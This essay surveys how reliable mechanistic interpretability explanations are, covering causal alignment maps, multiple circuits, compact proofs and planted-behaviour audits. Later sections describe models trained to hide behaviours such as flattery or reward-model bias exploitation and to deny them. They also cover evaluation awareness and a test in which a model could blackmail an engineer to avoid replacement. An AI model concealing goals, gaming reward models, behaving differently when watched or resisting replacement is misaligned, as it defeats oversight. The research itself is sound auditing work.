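| The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite | True of texts and digital images |
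| No layer loses any information about the input | Almost certain for transformers, the usual design of language models, with random weights and exact arithmetic; seems roughly true in practice |
| In every layer, some activations would produce any given output | Can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output |
| The network has room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
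| The network solves the task | Researchers seldom ask how a network does something it can't do |

Roughly, the theorem holds because each layer's activations still identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute the algorithm's values itself and relabel the activations with them, whatever the network was doing. For each swap, it can then supply activations that lead to the required output.

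By the result, "Some map matches this algorithm to this network" is true of every network that meets the assumptions. Under the 1952 theory, the claim gives no information to someone who already knows that the network meets them, because it rules out nothing further. "Some rotation matches this algorithm to this network" is more informative because it can be false of such a network.

Sutter and colleagues went further than the theorem with experiments on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm first works out the order of the names. With complex maps, the algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. With linear maps, which can only form weighted sums of activations, its match to the Pythia model with 410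 million weights came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

A perfect map can exist without anyone being able to find it. On the matching task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that begins by copying the first object. Its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent even with complex maps, probably because the maps weren't powerful enough. Learned maps can also fail on new inputs. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names the map hadn't seen in training.

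This failure on new names supports the main reply to the theorem. Geiger and colleagues accept that, with unrestricted maps, every such network implements every such algorithm. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that ordinary physical systems run any program if "running a program" is defined loosely. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. If a child solves the matching task by comparing pairs, she should also manage it with arrows that point up or down. A good explanation lets us predict this, while a map contrived to fit shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect anything about arrows. They cite later work in which Huang and colleagues used variables found with linear maps to predict how models would handle changed versions of a task, such as one with a price in another currency.

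Prediction on new inputs is a fairer test, because a contrived map can fail it. It helps less if someone wants to explain one fixed behaviour of one network. Geiger and colleagues say it is hard to see what such a person could demand beyond a causal match.

### Linear maps can mislead too

The theorem doesn't apply if researchers are restricted to linear maps, but that restriction needs justification. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store information in non-linear ways. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. If such cases exist, a search limited to linear maps will miss them.

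Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an absurd grammar rule, under which a sentence about a man takes "is" and a sentence about a woman takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but a swap can make one appear to.

For example, suppose one activation is −1 for a sentence about a man and +1 for a sentence about a woman, and has no effect on the verb. A second activation is −0.5 for both sentences. The verb is singular when this second number is negative and plural when it is positive. The map replaces the two numbers with their sum and difference, and the swap copies only the sum.

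| | Gender number | Verb number | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about a man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Sentence about a woman | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Man's sentence with the woman's sum | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The verb number is now positive, so the model writes "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, but the map created the connection. Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature and found one for this rule in a Pythia model.

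The same problem can affect more plausible hypotheses than the rule about men and women. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B does this too, then replacing its "carry" variable with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a linear map for which such swaps worked well. But when they deleted the two directions in the activations that the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally rely on these directions to add, even though they can control its answer. It isn't proof, because models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

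Accurate swaps therefore show that researchers can steer the output, but not whether the network normally produces it in the same way.

### 45,702 explanations of one small network

In a small enough network, researchers can count the explanations that pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logic gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either is true.

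They looked for explanations in both directions, from circuits to algorithms and from algorithms to places in the network.

| What they looked for | Criterion | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit computes XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Each neuron's activations fit a logic gate, given what its inputs stand for | 45,543 |
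| Places for two chosen algorithms | Every swap gives the output that the algorithm predicts | 159 |

Méloux and colleagues listed 56 algorithms that the network might have run. They tested two of them, and both fitted perfectly. Testing the others could only have added to the total of 45,702.

One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes "at least one" if we read activations of 1 and 2 as true, and "both" if we read only 2 as true. Each choice changes what the neurons in the next layer can stand for.

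As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, in a search that covered only some of the possibilities. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one place where an algorithm could be located. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers but didn't solve the problem of multiple explanations. The problem also arose in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

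### Is none of them true, or are several?

Whether the explanations can all be true depends on whether each is meant to rule out the others. "This circuit can compute XOR by itself" is true of all 85 circuits, and "this neuron's activation shows whether at least one input is 1" is compatible with "this neuron's activation shows whether both are". But "the network computes XOR with this circuit and no other" can be true of at most one circuit, and may be true of none. This exclusive claim has more content in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's sense, because it implies the weaker claim that the circuit can compute XOR by itself. People who speak of "the circuit" for a task are making the exclusive claim, usually with evidence only for the weaker one.

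Modest claims about language models can also be true together. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer "Scar". Giving 12 selected neurons the activations they have for the first step alone often shifted the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one, as from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The full group shifted the preference on 28 questions, and on 17 of them two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer.

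Different circuits may also be different samples of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of words gave different circuits that did the same thing.

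This result doesn't hold everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports alternative circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. Such circuits imply conflicting predictions that further experiments could test, so at least one is wrong as an account of the whole behaviour.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always show which one is true. Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one just because it has one more node. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case where two minimal explanations are equally simple because a symmetry of the model maps each onto the other.

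Some researchers may not mind if several explanations work equally well. Méloux and colleagues note that explanations can be useful for prediction and control without being unique. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics seem to describe different things but make identical predictions. Having several explanations is acceptable to someone who wants to change a model's answer, but less acceptable to a safety inspector if the model considered deceiving its user according to only one of two equally successful explanations.

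### Is there something to be faithful to?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's behaviour has only one correct explanation. In their view, a network that handles new inputs well must have learned some of the structure of the world, and its internal steps already amount to an explanation of its behaviour. They call the correct explanation the "ur-explanation", an idealised statement of those steps. Part of their case adapts Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true.

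They can then define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match the network's own. Matching the outputs isn't enough, because the two ways of computing XOR have the same outputs but different intermediate steps. One could therefore be a faithful explanation of a network when the other isn't.

This definition specifies what a true explanation would be true of, but it is less helpful for finding one. "The model carries the one" doesn't imply any particular activations until someone says which activations stand for carrying. That requires an alignment map, and choosing the map was the original problem. Without a map, the safest way to match every activation is to write out the network's complete formula, which is perfectly faithful but useless to most readers.

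The argument from success also fails to single out one explanation, because a network's success is a reason to think that it learned something systematic, but not a reason to prefer one of its circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could fairly object that the XOR network had little to generalise, since it had only four combinations of inputs to learn. But the network for handwritten digits had to classify varied images, and its last layers still contained thousands of working circuits.

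Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that reading an explanation off a network always requires assumptions. They note that sparse autoencoders assume that features are linear and rarely active, and that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. So they are realists about the target but cautious about the methods. A critic can share their caution and still doubt that there is a single target.

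### Beliefs and goals

Explanations of what a model believes or wants are even harder to check. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers will need such explanations. They describe the model's propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes like belief or desire towards something that could be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. We can find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model without knowing whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, since a model that predicts a war is very different from one that aims to start it.

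Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", which means recording a system's most relevant attitudes over time. To avoid arguments over whether AI systems have minds, he uses "attitudes" in a broad sense, in which even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. When a verbalizer outputs that a model plans to rhyme with "rabbit", it already produces an entry for such a log, but the entry still has to be checked for truth.

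He connects the project with "radical interpretation", which the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis discussed in the 1970s. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Davidson's interpreter had only Karl's behaviour to go on. Interpretability researchers are closer to Lewis's position, because they have all of a network's weights and activations. But they still face Lewis's problem, because a physical description of Karl doesn't come with labels for his beliefs.

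Beliefs and desires also have to be tested together. Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. The odd-number experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 is similarly ambiguous, because a belief about penalties combined with a desire for reward would lead to the same choice as a new instruction to avoid even numbers.

### Is the circle vicious?

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that an experiment tests a hypothesis only together with assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. If the prediction fails, scientists can't tell by logic alone which of these to give up.

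Explanations are also tested together with other assumptions. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero lowered a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons seemed to matter, but giving them their activations from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. Whether the test supports "these neurons carry information about Paris" depends on which of these two changes we assume removes a neuron's contribution.

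A failed prediction is also ambiguous, because it might show that the explanation is false or that the network made a mistake. Suppose a network fits the pair-matching algorithm except on one input, which it gets wrong. Geiger and colleagues say that we might describe the network as misrepresenting that input. We could also write a more complicated algorithm with an exception for that input, which would fit perfectly. Likewise, if the six-picture unit didn't activate on a photograph of a hairless cat, "pets" might be the wrong label, or the right label for a unit that sometimes makes mistakes.

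The sociologist Harry Collins described a more troubling case in *Changing Order* (1985). Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, but others built detectors that found none. To know which detectors worked, physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect, and to know that, they needed a working detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. Physicists tried testing the detectors with artificial pulses of known energy, but Collins argued that this helps only if real waves resemble the pulses. Researchers who test their methods by planting a known mechanism in a network likewise need to know whether natural mechanisms resemble the planted one.

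Other circles have turned out to be harmless. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang asks how anyone could have known that the liquid in a thermometer expands evenly as it warms before they had a trusted thermometer to check it against. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by comparing thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers. He could find that a type of thermometer was unreliable without knowing the true temperature.

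Similar comparisons can expose bad methods in interpretability. Complex alignment maps fail an even simpler comparison, because they give perfect scores to random networks that can't do the task. Linear maps do better because their scores roughly follow what the network has learned, but parasite features show that they can still mislead. In the copying task, repeated searches gave different results for individual connections but consistent results for what the circuits did, so claims about the circuits' function are more reliable than claims about any one connection.

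Comparing instruments can't reveal an error they all share. Several language models could agree on a wrong description because they learned from similar text, just as all air thermometers could be slightly off in the same way. Physicists eventually corrected the air thermometer using thermodynamics, which defines temperature without reference to any particular substance. There is no comparable theory of what activations represent.

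## Which independent checks exist, and how far do they reach?

Formal proof is the most independent check, because a valid proof stays valid even if the explanation behind it is false. So far, proofs cover only tiny networks or single layers of larger ones. For whole language models, researchers must rely on weaker checks, such as planting facts for a method to find, testing new predictions, and comparing methods that fail in different ways. None of these checks directly shows what a model believes.

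### Proofs that don't trust the explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Their explanation is that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. They used this explanation to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right.

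Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, proves the exact share without an explanation. An explanation allows a shorter proof because one calculation can cover many inputs. The proof assumes that any part of the network left unexplained behaves in the worst possible way.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.9% |
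| Use a little of the explanation | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use all of it | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Use all of it, with cruder limits on the worst case | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row, but the guarantee weakens because small unexplained errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network separately, each error was small, but they couldn't rule out that the errors reinforced each other. The limit they could prove on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade causal explanations from any source, with a tighter guarantee indicating accuracy and a shorter proof indicating simplicity.

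Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, state the requirement that makes this check independent. If θ stands for the weights, π for the explanation and V for the program that computes the guarantee, then

V(θ, π) ≤ actual accuracy of θ

for every π, true or false. A false explanation can make the guarantee useless, but never wrong.

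Their networks learned to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. V uses π to build an idealised network and calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others on each input. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network, and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

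This guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. On average, it took about a third as long as running every input. The guarantee was zero for roughly half of the networks, and many of those turned out not to work as the explanation describes. A rival explanation from earlier research got a guarantee of zero for all 100. Wu and colleagues don't treat a zero as strong evidence against an explanation, though, because turning an informal explanation into a calculation takes judgement. They may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions about the rival, which does get some properties of the neurons right.

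Even a tight guarantee proves only a fact about accuracy. It supports the explanation indirectly, because a false explanation would be unlikely to shorten the proof so much. The method also needs a claim precise enough to prove, such as "the network picks the largest of four numbers". Nobody has a formal definition of "the model suspects a test", so the method can't yet be applied to that claim.

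### How large a network can proofs cover?

The networks that Gross and colleagues studied lack multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons that make up much of a language model. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analysed an MLP in a network that adds numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. They found that its neurons together approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. This let them put an upper limit on the MLP's error without running it on every input.

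Researchers wrote these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. For a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gives useful guarantees only within single MLP layers. Across the whole model, the errors are too large to guarantee anything.

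Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use formal verification to check whether a sparse autoencoder, or a similar stand-in, matches a layer of the real model. If it doesn't, a correct description of a feature may apply only to the stand-in. They put bounds on the largest mismatch that can occur when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. Finding a bad replacement gives a lower bound, and a proof gives an upper bound. For GPT-2, both bounds rise in later layers.

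Retraining the autoencoder for one GPT-2 layer cut the proven limit by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed in 21 per cent of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym. They checked each layer separately because their verifiers can't yet handle a whole model.

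Proofs also don't solve the problem of multiple explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that circuits in image networks match the full network over whole regions of inputs, whereas tiny changes to an input can break circuits checked only on samples. But in the paper's toy example, a network of six parts outputs the second of two bits, and two different circuits match it exactly, neither of which works if it loses a part. One is a single part that passes on the second bit. The other has two parts, which compute the first bit and whether the two bits differ.

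Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, takes this approach. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC tests an explanation by using it to estimate the network's accuracy from the weights alone. A good estimate should be at least as close to the true accuracy as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing.

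ARC also counts how many bits of surprise an explanation leaves or relies on. To explain a network with 10 weights, it had to check the signs and sizes of the weights (14 bits), make four comparisons (4 bits), and confirm two near-equalities (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. ARC considers this network fully understood because training plausibly needed at least that many bits to select it. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. It failed to fully understand one with 432 weights, but worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons do.

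In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described matching random sampling as surprisingly difficult. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports progress on networks with random weights but lists trained networks as a key challenge. Explaining trained networks will probably require a record of how training changed them.

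### Planting facts for a method to find

Researchers can also build a known structure into a network and see whether a method finds it. The strictest way is to write the weights directly. Google DeepMind's Tracr does this by compiling a short program into a transformer, so researchers know where each step happens. InterpBench instead contains transformers trained to have a known circuit, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary networks. These tests are good at exposing failures. For example, most of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders missed the artificial features they were tested on. Success is harder to interpret, because a compiled network may be much tidier than a natural one.

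Researchers usually plant a behaviour in a language model through training. They then know what they trained the model to do but not how its weights do it, so they can check claims about the model's habits or aims, but not about its circuits.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was also trained not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model with various tools and could make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

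| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many machine-written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the start of the reply already written | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Among models with the weaker kind of training against confessing, these tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for those that had learned from documents, but only from 33.5 to 34.4 per cent for those that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little with either group.

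A failed audit doesn't prove that a tool's output was uninformative. Some tools produced relevant evidence, but the investigator didn't use them enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into the right guess.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a more elaborate hidden behavior. Its training documents described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

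According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. The result depended on the layer. The output of a verbalizer for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned biases in reward models, while the output of one for a later layer named only individual biases. When agents could search the pretraining documents, searching worked well on its own and the autoencoders didn't help.

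The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the invented study. Its correct statements could have come from its own weights, as the verbalizers' answers about invented people did. This might not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the target learned, but it makes the wins weaker evidence that the verbalizer read the activations accurately.

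### Do planted facts resemble natural ones?

Planted facts may be much easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 planted models and found traces of their extra training in their activations, even on seemingly unrelated text. These traces completely overpowered those of ordinary chat training. The paper concludes that the traces are artificially strong, because ordinary training covers many topics and goals at once.

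In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a tendency to bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

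Activation oracles and three other methods could reveal a planted quirk much more easily in some models than in others, even when the models behaved alike. Building the quirk into part of the model's original training, which is more realistic, often made it harder to find. It was generally far harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating the conversations of another model with the quirk. No other training method made quirks consistently easy or hard to find across quirks, models and interpretability methods. A high score on models with planted quirks may therefore reflect how the quirks were planted as much as how well the method works.

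*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) studies Chinese models that already censor some topics, so nothing had to be planted in them. The most reliable ways to get truthful answers were to leave out the usual chat formatting, include examples in the prompt, or train the model on general honesty data. The best techniques also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Researchers can check the answers against facts about the world, but they must still infer whether the model knew the truth when it said something false.

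### New predictions

Researchers can test an explanation without an answer key by using it to predict something they haven't yet looked at. This works best when rival explanations make different predictions. For example, researchers could use a picture of a hamster to decide between the explanations "pets" and "dogs and cats".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a prediction of this kind. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the verbalizer's explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples.

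This prediction would have high content by Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, because it rules out most of what the training data could have looked like. It was also about something in neither the prompt nor the activations. But the researchers made the prediction, not the verbalizer, and they had also seen the strange replies. Finding the examples doesn't confirm other claims in the explanations, such as the claim that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. To know how reliable such predictions are, we would also have to count the ones that fail.

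Changing activations is another way to test a prediction, as with the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse", but such tests can be too easy to pass. Earlier researchers had used them to support the rival explanation of the networks that combine reorderings. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network that the rival explanation could not fit, and the results again seemed to support it. They conclude that, in this case, such experiments could give strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it. Compact proofs have the opposite strengths, so the two methods work well together.

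### Agreement between methods

In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the model relied more on its own answer than on the tool's.

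This agreement is weaker evidence if the methods tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two methods gives a positive result 80 per cent of the time when a claim is true and 30 per cent of the time when it is false, and that the claim is initially as likely to be true as false. A positive result from one method raises the claim's probability to 73 per cent. A positive result from the second raises it further to 88 per cent if the two err independently, but leaves it at 73 per cent if the second always repeats the first.

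Verbalizers and attribution graphs have partly different faults. A verbalizer can invent details, while an attribution graph can only show concepts for which the autoencoder has a feature. But language models often write the labels for those features, so the same misuse of a word could appear in the output of both methods.

Two methods may also agree on only part of a claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features generally supported the verbalizer's explanations, but the explanations were often more specific than the features. For example, an active feature for animals would be consistent with a plan to use "rabbit" as the rhyme, but it wouldn't confirm that the planned word was "rabbit".

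A less demanding check is to compare one verbalizer's explanations at different points in a text. Claims that recurred across the last ten tokens were more likely to be true of the text. As with Regnault's thermometers, though, this check can't reveal an error that the instrument makes every time.

### Does the model think it is in a test?

A model may behave better if it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness and want to detect it even when the model doesn't mention it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced but didn't. Its reasoning never mentioned a test, but one of the verbalizer's explanations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

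Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they have no ground truth for whether a model believes it is being evaluated, because they can't observe its beliefs. So they made changes that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether their measure rose or fell accordingly. The measure uses explanations from 50 random points in the model's responses. If a language model judges that any of them expresses evaluation awareness, the whole transcript is counted as showing it. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with this judge 97 per cent of the time. The judge therefore seems to read the explanations as people do, but the explanations could still be false.

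| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of real use | More awareness | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% of internal coding sessions |
| Adding or subtracting a direction in the activations linked to testing | More or less awareness | As expected on all six tests |
| Making test prompts more realistic | Less awareness | The same or lower on all 11 tests, though several differences were within noise |

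On 7 of the 10 tests in the first row, the model never said it was in a test. Anthropic reports that the measure detected awareness on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

Tests often have a recognisable format, and the verbalizer may be responding to that format even if the model has no suspicion that affects its behaviour. Some explanations mention SWE-bench by name. Making a prompt more realistic also changes its text, so a measure of how test-like the text looks would fall too. Comparing these results with those of a judge that sees only the transcripts would help to separate the effect of the format from suspicion in the model.

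Changing the activations directly avoids rewriting the prompt, but it assumes that the chosen direction represents the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers found this direction by comparing activations for a prompt that said the model was being tested with those for a similar prompt that didn't, so it might represent the topic of testing instead.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbalizer has little scope to draw its own conclusions, because it receives only one activation at a time. They also consider asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. The model might then notice clues it missed during the conversation, or it might lie. These faults differ from the verbalizer's, so knowing how often the two methods agree would be useful.

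The percentages don't show how confident the model is. Counting a transcript as aware if any of 50 explanations qualifies also turns a small rate per explanation into a large rate per transcript. If each explanation independently had a 0.6 per cent chance of qualifying, about 26 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states. On the blackmail test, it identified fewer transcripts than the model's own statements did, and even explanations taken right next to those statements didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.
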